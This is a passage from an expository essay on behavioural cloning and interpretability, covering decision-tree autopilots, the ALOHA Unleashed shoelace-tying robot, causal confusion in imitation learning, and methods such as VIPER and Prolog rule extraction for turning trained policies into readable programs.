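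When the cloned car was right of centre, for example, it held the wheel still one time in four because its driver had. A decision tree normally gives only the most common action, so it would steer left every time. If the driver held the wheel still because his attention had wandered, the tree would remove his mistake.

The effect also appeared in harder tasks. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) reports an autopilot with 72 separate learned behaviours that controlled a simulated F-16 fighter more tightly than the pilot it copied.

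The researchers had therefore extracted the pilot's most common response to each situation, as far as the recorded variables could distinguish situations. He may never have flown a whole flight that way, and he may not have been able to. All the knowledge came from him, but the smooth performance came partly from the way the program summarised his actions. Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko reviewed four tasks and found that the best clones always came from one person's examples, so the smoothness didn't come from pooling several experts.

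The program can also remove something useful, because it cannot distinguish a mistake from an important but unusual action. Michie describes a version of the pole-balancing task in which the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. The clone, which was built only to copy the expert, kept the cart near the middle as he had and balanced the pole more steadily than he did. But the crossings came from errors and the movements that corrected them, so the clone, which made fewer errors, seldom crossed the middle and scored badly.

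### Clones without goals

Urbančič and Bratko's review covered pole balancing, flight simulation, scheduling telephone lines and their own experiments with a simulated container crane. Researchers had made successful clones and seen the clean-up effect in all four. The weaknesses were also similar across the tasks. The same method could produce a good clone from one set of recordings and a bad one from another, and clones often failed if the task changed slightly. The clones' rules gave some insight into how people controlled the system, but didn't make clear what caused what or what the person was trying to achieve.

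A rule that copies a crane operator's actions can leave out his goals. A trolley carries a container on a long rope, and the operator has to stop the trolley at the right place without leaving the container swinging. If the container swings ahead, he may briefly speed the trolley up to catch it, even though he is about to stop. A rule to speed up at this position and angle may reproduce the action, but it doesn't include the purpose, which is to remove the swing. If the destination moves by ten metres, the rule will still apply at the old position.

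Bain and Sammut had the same problems with flying. The rules were also too long to read. The original clone's rules for landing took up 8,542 lines of code, which made them hardly more useful to a reader than a list of a neural network's weights.

One early fix was to ask the expert again. David Stirling's system, CHURPS, required someone to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each thing the operator wants to control. It used the ratings to work out which control to use in many situations, including some in which a control had failed, and then compressed the results into decision trees. CHURPS flew more smoothly and robustly than the earlier clones, but it needed much more exact instructions. For the left turn, the original pilots had been told only when to begin and which heading to finish on, while CHURPS needed target values and tolerances for roll, pitch, airspeed and rate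 of climb.

Bain and Sammut tried to learn more of this from the recordings. Their system, GRAIL, learned two sets of rules. The first gave the goal, such as the angle the nose should have at a certain height and distance from the runway. The second gave the effects of the controls. If the nose was 1 unit below its goal, for example, GRAIL used the second set to find the elevator setting that would raise it at a speed of 1, which was −0.19.

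| Stage | Original clone | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 221 lines, from 30 flights | 65 lines, from 1 flight |
| Landing | 8,542 lines, from 30 flights | 680 lines, from 5 flights |

The landing figures make GRAIL look better than it was. It approached the runway reasonably well but could not yet land as well as the original clone, so some of the missing lines may have been necessary. Its goal rules were short but not always meaningful. One changed the target angle at a height of 1,918.65 feet, a number that probably no pilot had in mind. Bain and Sammut acknowledged that the rules lacked many of the features, including visual ones, that a pilot might use to set goals.

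In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) developed the idea further. Their clones could fly in turbulence and reuse the manoeuvres they had learned when flying a route that also included new ones.

### Two lines about flying

Bratko and his colleague Dorian Šuc found a simpler way to describe the goals. Working on the container crane, they separated the path the operator was trying to follow from the way the crane responds to its controls. In 2004, *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, by Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, applied the same approach to flight. Three pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky and then landed.

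The learning program did not look for exact numbers. It looked for relationships in which one quantity consistently rises or falls as another rises. From some of the recordings it produced a strategy with only two rules:

- The further the next window is to the left, the more the aircraft should bank to the left.
- The higher the next window is, the more the nose should point up.

The same rules apply to the right and downwards. Recordings of a more experienced pilot gave a slightly longer version, in which the correct nose angle also depended on the flaps.

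These rules explain how to reach a window much better than thousands of lines of code do, but anyone flying by them still has to decide how much to bank. Šuc and colleagues tested this by randomly generating 50 sets of numbers that fitted the rules and some basic facts about flying. Of these, 27 completed or nearly completed the circuit and 23 failed, so the rules alone were not a complete procedure.

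The successful versions were quite robust. The researchers tested ten that had completed the original circuit perfectly. All ten finished at least nearly as well as required in turbulence, and eight did so on a changed route that included a climbing right turn none of the pilots had flown. A very simple controller that set the bank angle to 1.8 times the angle to the window also worked, and it still did well when the researchers changed 1.8 to 3.

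The exact number mattered little, and rough rules were enough for the steam engine, because both systems could keep correcting their errors. If the aircraft turns too far, the window ends up on its other side, and the same rule turns it back. A short description is more likely to work when the system can keep correcting itself.

Besides the two rules, the controller needed a model of how the aircraft responds, a small tree for the flaps, and another for the airspeed. The airspeed tree depended on positions along this circuit, so it might not work for other flights.

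### How much people supplied by hand

In all these projects, people did a good deal of the work before the learning program started.

| System | What the program worked out | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's chess program | How to combine the properties at each level | The properties, the intermediate concepts and the examples |
| *Learning to Fly* | Which control setting to use in each situation | The seven stages, the code for switching between them, the reaction delay and the ranges for control settings |
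| CHURPS | Short rules for choosing a control | Ratings of each control's effects, and exact goals for each stage |
| GRAIL | Goals and the effects of controls | Which variables to use, and how to turn a goal angle into a rate of movement |
| Šuc and colleagues | How bank and pitch depend on the next window | The windows, the angles to them, the four quantities to predict and basic facts about flying |

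These rules are readable largely because of the right-hand column. The two lines about flying are short because the recordings already included the angle from the aircraft to the next window. If the pilots' positions had been recorded only as distances from the runway, the program would have had to discover that this angle was important.

A chess experiment by Michie and Michael Bain shows how much such choices can matter. The task was to decide whether a position with two kings and a rook was legal, given only six numbers for the row and column of each piece. Decision trees learned from 700 examples were right 67 per cent of the time, no better than always answering "legal". When the researchers added the 15 differences between pairs of those numbers, accuracy rose to about 98 per cent, even though the differences contained no new information about the position. But the trees still had 40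 to 50 nodes, so their rules were not easy to read.

Another of Sammut's projects let people choose between explaining and demonstrating. In Parvaz, a system he developed with G. M. Shiraz, an autopilot started with no useful rules and a trainer watched it fly. When it made a mistake, the trainer could pause the simulator. Parvaz then showed the current instrument readings beside those from the situation that had led to the faulty rule, and the trainer pointed out which differences mattered. Or the trainer could fly that part of the route, and the program would learn new rules from the recording.

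Trainers could state rules for most of the flight. For the difficult parts, especially landing, some found it easier to take over and show the autopilot what to do.

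## What does a network trained on demonstrations know that its builders cannot state?

When trainers took over from Parvaz to demonstrate a landing, the program still turned their flying into rules. A neural network trained on demonstrations gives its builders a working policy and a very long list of numbers, but no rules they can print.

In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) trained one such network to tie shoelaces by controlling two robot arms directly from camera images. As far as they knew, no earlier network had tied a shoelace that way.

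### How ALOHA Unleashed learned to tie a bow

The researchers collected 5,133 demonstrations of shoelace tying. A human operator moved two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger arms beside the shoe copied the movement of every joint. Each larger arm had a two-jawed gripper. In 2,212 of the demonstrations, the shoe started in the centre of the table with its laces stretched out. In the other 2,921, the shoe could be turned by up to 45 degrees and the laces could lie untidily, so the operator often had to straighten them first.

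Shoelaces were one of five tasks for which 35 operators recorded a total of more than 26,000 demonstrations over eight months. The operators were not researchers and worked from written instructions, but some needed more than that. For shoelaces and crumpled shirts, the researchers also taught the best strategy in a short in-person tutorial.

The network processes a scene in stages:

1. Four cameras each supply a colour image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high. An image-recognition network turns each image into a grid of 300 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
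2. Another 512 numbers describe the current positions of the joints and grippers. This makes 1,201 descriptions in all.
3. An encoder with 85 million adjustable numbers combines them, so that the description of one part of the scene can depend on any other part. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.
4. A decoder with 55 million adjustable numbers, also a transformer, uses the result to produce movements.

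The whole network has 217 million adjustable numbers, and training took about 265 hours on 64 specialised chips.

### From noise to arm movements

The decoder uses diffusion, a method better known from image generators, to produce movements in one-second chunks. Each chunk is a table of 700 numbers, with 50 rows, one for each fiftieth of a second, and 14 columns for the positions of six joints in each arm and the opening of each gripper.

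During training, the program takes a recorded chunk, a, and mixes it with random noise, ε. In the standard form of the method, the mixture at noise level k is

aₖ = √ᾱₖ · a + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

where ᾱₖ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the current situation s, and training adjusts it to predict the noise, by making ‖ε − ε_θ(aₖ, k, s)‖² small. As in other behavioural cloning, no term in this objective measures whether the bow holds.

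To move the arms, the program runs the process backwards. It fills the table with random numbers, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it and repeats. After 50 rounds, which take 0.043 seconds, the table contains a smooth movement. The arms carry out all 50 rows without using any new images, and then the process starts again.

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and can arrive at any one of several complete movements, which avoids compromises such as a grasp between a cup's handle and its rim. On crumpled shirts, Zhao and colleagues' diffusion policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a similar network without diffusion. Because the noise varies, the policy can respond differently to the same scene at different times, so an accurate description of it would have to give a range of movements for each situation.

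The robot tied the bow in 14 of 20 trials (70 per cent) from a tidy start and in 8 of 20 (40 per cent) from an untidy one. Each trial had a limit of 80 seconds, and a partly tied bow counted as a failure. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, and 8 successes would be unsurprising for a policy with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent.

The policy could straighten laces and often retried steps that went wrong. It failed to recover if the shoe tipped over or flipped around, or if the laces got tangled, because its training data did not include these situations.

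### Robots in 2026

When Google DeepMind announced ALOHA Unleashed in *Our latest advances in robot dexterity* (2024), it wrote that a large language model could tell you how to tie your shoes but could not tie them, even inside a robot. That contrast has since weakened. In November 2026, the robotics company XDOF had the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that it averaged a 41.2 per cent success rate, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had previously done on this test.

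At the start of December, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led the policies built specifically for robots on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo-Sim. It had an average success score of 36.05 across tasks, ahead of entries from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

These figures come from different tasks and don't show which robot is best. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, so their 70 per cent comes from a specialist network. Results can also depend heavily on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which uses real job scenes such as making milk tea and coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

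Some of the new robots do run on readable instructions. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a two-armed robot controlled by programs that a language model wrote in advance. The programs ran without the model and succeeded in 92.1 per cent of trials over eight tasks. An engineer can open one of them and look for the line that closes the gripper, which nobody can do with the shoelace network.

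### What the builders can and cannot state

The builders of ALOHA Unleashed can answer many questions about it exactly, but few of those answers concern the skill itself.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did it learn from? | 5,133 recordings of people tying bows through the robot |
| What did training optimise? | How well it predicts noise added to recorded movements |
| What is it made of? | Image networks, an encoder and a decoder, with 217 million adjustable numbers |
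| How well does it work? | 14 of 20 tidy starts, 8 of 20 untidy ones |
| What in the images makes it stop straightening and start the bow? | Unknown |
| Which sign of a slipping loop makes it grip again? | Unknown |
| How does it pull hard enough without a force sensor? | Unknown |

The written instructions for tying a bow don't specify how hard to pull, and nobody specified it for the policy either. The policy outputs positions, so how hard it pulls the lace depends on how far apart it moves the grippers. Zhao and colleagues were surprised that their policies could do precise work, such as pressing gears onto a shaft, with imprecise arms and only visual feedback.

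They did propose an explanation for one ability. The policies could pick up thin objects even though the robots differed slightly in where their arms and cameras were mounted. They speculated that the policies might be adjusting each gripper relative to the object in view instead of relying on exact joint positions. The hypothesis is sensible, but they could not confirm it from the design alone, even though they knew every detail of it.

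The builders' knowledge of the data has similar limits. Zhao and colleagues could replay every recording, but they could only guess what each one had contributed to the policy. In one experiment, they trained a policy on 2,164 shirt demonstrations, and it succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Using only the shorter half raised this to 55 per cent, perhaps because quick demonstrations contain fewer mistakes, but using only the shortest quarter gave 40 per cent. They suggested that the policy needs some clumsy demonstrations because these include recoveries from mistakes.

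Newer systems may make even that guess harder. Dream Labs, a robotics company, says that its Dream-1 model can control robots it was not trained on and do tasks nobody has shown it (*Zero-Shot to New Robots*, from Dream Labs (2026)). If so, those tasks have no set of recordings like the 5,133 for tying a bow.

### 56,000 numbers and ten sentences

A rough calculation shows how much more detailed the policy's output is than a written instruction. In a trial that lasts the full 80 seconds, the policy outputs

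14 numbers × 50 times a second × 80 seconds = 56,000 numbers.

The policy outputs about 56,000 numbers, 48,000 for the joints and the rest for the grippers. An instruction of ten twelve-word sentences has 120 words, so the policy outputs about 467 numbers for each word of the instruction.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because arms move smoothly and each row of the table is nearly the same as the one before. If an engineer kept only one row per second and joined the rows with smooth curves, 1,120 numbers might describe the movement fairly well. That is still far more numbers than a person would want to read, but a computer could store them easily.

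The bigger problem is that all 56,000 numbers describe only one performance. Replaying them would probably fail if someone moved the shoe, as with the two-motor machine. The policy can adjust to a moved shoe because it takes new images every second. Each set of four images contains about 3.7 million numbers, which adds up to 295 million over the whole trial. Different images would have led to different movements, and the skill consists of all these possible responses, not only the ones recorded in one trial.

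### Why the weights are not a readable procedure

A printout of the network's weights would completely describe the policy, since the weights determine every response. But a person could not read the printout as a procedure, for several separate reasons.

One reason the skill is hard to state is that it is a feedback law, which assigns an action to every situation. Such a law can be short if its inputs are already meaningful, like the angle to the next window in the flight simulator. The shoelace network receives pixels, and nothing in them is labeled "loop" or "slack". Anyone writing out its feedback law would first have to specify which of the countless possible images show a slack lace.

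*KnotDLO*, a knot-tying system by Dinkel, Navaratna and colleagues (2025), avoids this by having people choose the terms. It represents the rope as a chain of straight segments, compares the rope's current shape with the next shape it should have, and calculates where to grasp the rope and where to move it. A reader can follow this because shapes and grasp points are familiar ideas. The robot tied a simple overhand knot in 8 of 16 trials, using one hand and without learning from demonstrations.

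The network also has no separate part for each step. The decoder uses the same 55 million numbers whether the robot is straightening a lace, making a loop or pulling it tight. Each row of its output can draw on any of the 1,201 descriptions of the scene. Printed at 5,000 numbers to a page, the whole network would fill 43,400 pages, and no page would be about the half-knot. Changing one number might slightly alter the robot's movements at every stage.

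Much of a printout of a network's weights has nothing to do with the skill, because networks with different weights can behave identically. If an engineer swaps two units in one layer, together with all their connections, the printout changes but every output stays the same. A layer of only ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without affecting the outputs. Networks of different sizes can also perform equally well. Zhao and colleagues' smaller network, with 150 million adjustable numbers, had the same success rates on shirts as the one with 217 million, at 75 per cent for tidy shirts and 70 per cent for crumpled ones. Equal scores do not prove that the two networks made the same movements, and comparing their weights number by number would not show whether they did.

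Finally, someone studying a policy may be looking for a rule it doesn't contain. A policy can behave predictably even though nothing inside it represents the pattern in its behavior.

### The chess program that "wants" its queen out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known example in a 1977 review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recounts that a designer of chess programs had complained about a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

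Suppose a chess program adds a point for every square its pieces attack and looks for moves that raise the total. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares, while a knight attacks at most 8. Moving the queen out will often raise the score more than any other move, so the program will keep doing it. An engineer who wanted to remove this habit could search for the rule behind it and never find one, because the code contains nothing about the opening and scores the queen like any other piece.

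Fodor replied that a system needs to represent a rule explicitly only if it consults the rule. The chess program represents the board because it has to look up where the pieces are, but it never looks up any advice about queens. Fodor and Dennett largely agree about the program, but they disagree about how much of human thinking works the same way.

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, applied Dennett's argument to neural networks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He questioned the idea that a long enough catalogue of a network's internal features, each standing for something a person can understand, would completely describe what the network does. He argued that many concepts do have such features, but that a network could also have knowledge with no feature of its own.

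Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may choose one move over another because a very deep search found that the first leads to better positions. The program must register its choice somewhere, but it may contain no statement of the reason. Smith also warned of a regress much like Ryle's. Finding a chessboard represented inside a player only raises the question of how the player chooses a move on that internal board. At some point, a mechanism has to respond without looking anything up. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong.

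The shoelace policy may have regularities of this kind too. Zhao and colleagues observed it switch from straightening the shoe to tying the loops, which they called "mode switching". The policy receives only the latest images and joint positions, so it has no record of the steps it has completed, but the state of the lace shows how far the task has got. The policy may therefore have no internal switch or list of steps, and might just respond to untidy laces with movements that straighten them and to straight laces with movements that start a bow. "Straighten first, then tie" would then describe its behaviour correctly without being a rule it uses.

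The network might instead classify each scene as "ready to tie" or "not ready", and researchers might then be able to find that classification with tools that read its internal activity. The videos of the robot are consistent with both possibilities.

### The brake light

A policy can also respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of this problem, called causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

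De Haan and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not report a test with a real brake light. Some invented numbers show why a learning algorithm can so easily make this mistake. Suppose a ten-minute recording has ten moments per second, or 6,000 in all, and the driver makes 20 stops of three seconds each, so he is braking at 600 of them. The light comes on one moment after he presses the pedal and goes off one moment after he releases it. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong once at the start and once at the end of each stop, or 40 times in all, and matches the driver 99.3 per cent of the time.

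When the policy drives, the same rule never stops the car. The light is off at the start, so the policy does not brake, and the light stays off. The rule that treated high airspeed as a reason for full thrust is circular in the same way.

The mistake confuses seeing with doing. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference in the notation of causal inference, where "do" means that someone sets a value from outside. In the invented recording, the driver is braking at 580 of the 600 moments when the light is on:

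P(brake | light on) = 97 per cent

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) = 10 per cent

If a mechanic switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual. The recording contains no such moments, so behavioural cloning learns only how often the driver brakes when the light is on in normal driving.

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in other tasks. In three Atari games, including Pong, they printed a number on the screen showing the player's previous action. They also gave the previous action to policies for two simulated control tasks. Players often repeat an action, so knowing the previous one helps to predict the next. Policies that received this information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, and some never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted unseen expert actions better but played the game worse.

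The same pattern appears in other researchers' published results on driving in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). A good match to recorded behaviour can therefore hide the problem, and the match may even improve as the driving gets worse.

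To find the true causes, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act as many different policies, each ignoring a different set of inputs, and then ran some of these policies to see which scored well. In the two control tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. They tested the method only in fairly simple settings. Asking the expert for extra answers helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

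More recent work uses other kinds of information to identify what caused the demonstrator's actions. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses recordings of where people looked during the demonstrations. A driver who brakes for a traffic light has probably looked at it, and has less reason to look at the dashboard.

Causal confusion remains a problem for current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it. Driving policies that receive the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some general robot policies associate actions with the camera's viewpoint and ignore the written instruction. Apart from the laborious option of repeatedly asking the expert for corrections, each form has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that any of these remedies works for another form. Some researchers reject the term "causal confusion" and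 attribute the failures to the unfamiliar situations that a policy's own actions lead it into. More data does not always help. In one system that the paper analyses, part of the correct answer already appears in the network's input, so copying it solves the training problem perfectly however many demonstrations there are.

### Several reasons for the same demonstrations

Demonstrations rarely show why the expert acted. De Haan and colleagues point out that if a policy receives n inputs, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They summarised each frame of Pong in 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion possible sets. Demonstrations rule out some of these, but many can remain.

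Suppose that in every recording of a shoelace, the operator pulls the first half-knot twice. The first pull always leaves it loose, and the second always makes it tight and brings the ends of the lace to the edge of the table. At least three reasons would fit all the recordings:

| Why the operator pulls again | If one pull makes it tight | If it is still loose after two |
|---|---|---|
| The half-knot is loose | Stops | Pulls a third time |
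| The tutorial said to pull twice | Pulls again | Stops |
| The ends have not reached the edge of the table | Depends on the length of the lace | Depends on the length of the lace |

Another thousand recordings of the same kind would not help to choose between them, but a recording in which one pull was enough would. Asking the operator might also help, but the answer would explain only the operator's own behavior. A policy trained on the recordings might depend on the looseness of the knot, the position of the ends, a mixture of both, or a shadow that fell across the shoe at that moment.

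Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe behavioural cloning as a way to learn how an expert acts, and inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn why. But learning a reward function does not remove the ambiguity. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which people compared pairs of robot performances and a program learned what they preferred. In all three robot tasks, the program could attribute the preferences to the wrong causes, even after many comparisons.

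An example from ALOHA Unleashed shows how hard it can be to explain why a policy does something, even when we know why the expert did it. One of the five tasks was to replace a robot's finger, which has to fit into a slot with millimetre precision. The operators pointed the idle arm's wrist camera at the slot to give the policy a better view, and the trained policy moves the arm in the same way. Covering that camera would show whether the insertion depends on the extra view. Even if it does, the view may not be why the policy moves the arm, because training would have copied the movement whether or not the view helped.

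## Can a trained policy be rewritten as a program people can read?

Engineers can run a trained policy in as many situations as they like and record what it does in each, which is more thorough than any interview with a human expert could be. They can then fit a second policy to the recorded actions, in the form of a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program. This is behavioural cloning with the network as the expert. The decision-tree autopilots of the 1990s were also built by behavioural cloning, but their builders had only a fixed set of recordings from human pilots.

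Most of the networks in this research learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward, rather than from demonstrations. Networks trained either way can be copied in much the same way, because copying mainly requires the network's outputs.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known algorithm of this kind, which builds on DAgger. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, but some matter far more than others. In a game where a cart must balance a pole, a push in the wrong direction does little harm when the pole is nearly upright but ends the game when the pole is about to fall.

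VIPER gives each state s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the policy takes action a now and the network chooses every later action. V(s) is the same total when the network chooses the current action too. Suppose the network's action leads to 100 more points. If the worst alternative leads to 99, the weight is 1, and if it leads to none, the weight is 100.

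Like DAgger, VIPER works in rounds, with the network as the expert. But before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from all the states collected so far, choosing them in proportion to their weights. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example to show why counting a policy's disagreements with the expert can mislead. One policy matches the expert at every step but one, where it misses the turn to the goal and so gets no reward. Another disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward by heading for a different exit.

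| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The three-node tree consists of one test and two possible actions. Plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Smaller trees may still be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that the extracted policy performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network.

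The weights are harder to get from a behavioural clone, because cloning doesn't estimate future rewards. For networks without such estimates, Bastani and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action. In a clone, this would emphasise states where the demonstrators almost never took some action, but mistakes in those states may not do the most damage.

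The trees' main purpose was to let a computer check the policy. A program that checks logical formulas found a fault in the simplified Pong tree within five seconds. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, and the checker then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

The original network did not make this mistake. The tree had matched the network's perfect score but still behaved differently in a situation the test games had not revealed. So the proof applies only to the tree, and the network could have other undiscovered faults.

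### A short program for a racing car

A decision tree can only test conditions and return an output, whereas a program can also do arithmetic and store recent events. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. There are too many possible programs to try them all, so they used a trained network to guide the search.

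The search started with a "sketch", a template that people write to limit which programs are allowed. This one allowed if-statements that switch between standard feedback controllers, and it left the numbers blank. The search tried short programs first and adjusted their numbers to match the network's actions. It then used the best program to race, collected corrections from the network much as DAgger does, and searched again.

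One result controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. In plainer notation, it is:

```
if distance from centre line < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                  target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target − engine speed)
             + 0.01  × (sum of the last five such differences)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed)
```

An engineer can see that this program holds the engine near a fixed speed and resists sudden changes. She might also suspect that the if-statement hardly matters, because the car will rarely be so close to the centre line. She could not have guessed this from the network's weights. Lap times on the easier track support her guess, since the best program without if-statements was only 0.04 seconds slower.

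The program took 1 minute 2 seconds to lap the easier track, compared with 54 seconds for the network. On the harder track it took 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a race on either track.

The programs also completed four tracks they had not been trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs generalised better because they drove more slowly, rather than because they were programs. To test this, the researchers trained new networks with a reward that discouraged speeding. Of the networks that learned to complete the easier track, 76 per cent also completed one unfamiliar track and 69 per cent completed the other. All four networks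 that learned the harder track completed both of the unfamiliar tracks they were tested on.

In a set of grid puzzles, a simple network also generalised well in most cases once it received the same limited information as the programs. A readable program may therefore generalise because someone removed distracting inputs.

### Prolog rules from a frozen policy

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, turned trained networks into programs in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The network stays frozen, so nothing about its training has to change. The method has three stages:

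- **Extraction** records the network's preferred action in every reachable state or, if there are too many, in a sample collected with DAgger.
- **Induction** builds an ordered list of rules. It repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most remaining cases with the fewest errors, and the first rule that applies decides the action.
- **Expansion** tries adding, deleting or reordering rules, and keeps a change only if the program then earns more reward.

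One task was DoorKey, in which a player on a grid must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. One network's rules, translated into English, were:

1. If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, open it.
4. If facing the door, try to open it.
5. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
6. If there is a path to the door, follow it.
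7. If something is in the way, turn right.
8. Otherwise, try to open whatever is ahead.

Anyone can follow this list, and a careful reader will notice that rule 3 is unnecessary, because rule 4 does the same thing. The rules also worked on grids of other sizes, although the method had extracted them from a network trained only on an 8×8 grid:

| Policy | 6×6 score | 8×8 score | 16×16 score | Typical size |
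|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 numbers |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| Tree using relations such as "facing the key" | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| Tree using grid coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

The two trees came from the same algorithm, so the difference comes from the terms each could use. "Facing the key" keeps its meaning on a larger grid, unlike "the player is in column 5". A person had to supply these terms. Garrido-Merchán also wrote the code that finds a path around walls, and the eight rules are short partly because "follow it" stands in for that code.

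The expansion stage was most useful in a similar two-room task with 16,944 reachable states. The rules extracted from networks that had not finished training were often poor, but after at most two changes, 14 of the 15 programs were optimal and the other was nearly so. All 15 beat the networks they came from, but agreed with them only about 71 per cent of the time. Garrido-Merchán calls the result a "repaired program" and not a faithful clone. Expansion is a good way to get a better player, but someone who wants to know what the network does should read the rules from before the repairs.

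He also gave three of the poor programs to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked it to diagnose them. Claude identified a condition in the rule for walking to the key that left the player stuck beside the door without the key. All four changes it proposed improved the programs, and all three programs became optimal. The automatic search had needed between 57 and 98 trials per program to reach the same result. The test was small, but it shows that a reader can use the rules to find and fix a fault.

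The method worked much less well when the inputs were physical measurements such as angles and speeds. A rule like "the angle is above 0.1" divides the possible situations along a line parallel to one axis. If the network changes its action along a diagonal, the rules have to approximate that diagonal with a staircase of small steps. With two variables, halving the error doubles the number of steps. With d variables, it multiplies the number of small regions the rules must distinguish by 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is 128 for eight variables.

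Landing a simulated spacecraft involves eight variables. On this task, a program with about 300 rules agreed with the network on about 78 per cent of states and scored 155, compared with 221 for the network. The rules did much better on pole balancing, which has four variables, but still scored lower than decision trees for all 15 networks.

### What 95 per cent agreement means

Suppose a tree chooses the same action as the network on 95 per cent of the steps in a 100-step task. If disagreements are independent, the chance that a run contains none is

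0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about one run in 170. An average run contains five disagreements. For half of all runs to contain none, the tree would have to agree on about 99.3 per cent of steps.

Disagreements are unlikely to be independent, though, because each moment of a task closely resembles the one before. Suppose the tree disagrees with the policy only when a shadow covers the shoe, which happens in one run out of 20 and lasts for the whole run. Then 95 per cent of runs contain no disagreement. If the tree instead disagrees at the same five steps of every run, as the gripper closes on the lace, every run contains disagreements. In both cases, the tree agrees with the policy on 95 per cent of steps.

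An engineer can avoid the assumption by counting the runs in which the tree and the network disagree, instead of the steps. The two take the same actions until their first disagreement, so she can find these runs using recordings of the network alone. After the first disagreement, the tree may enter situations that the network rarely reaches, and the 95 per cent figure no longer applies.

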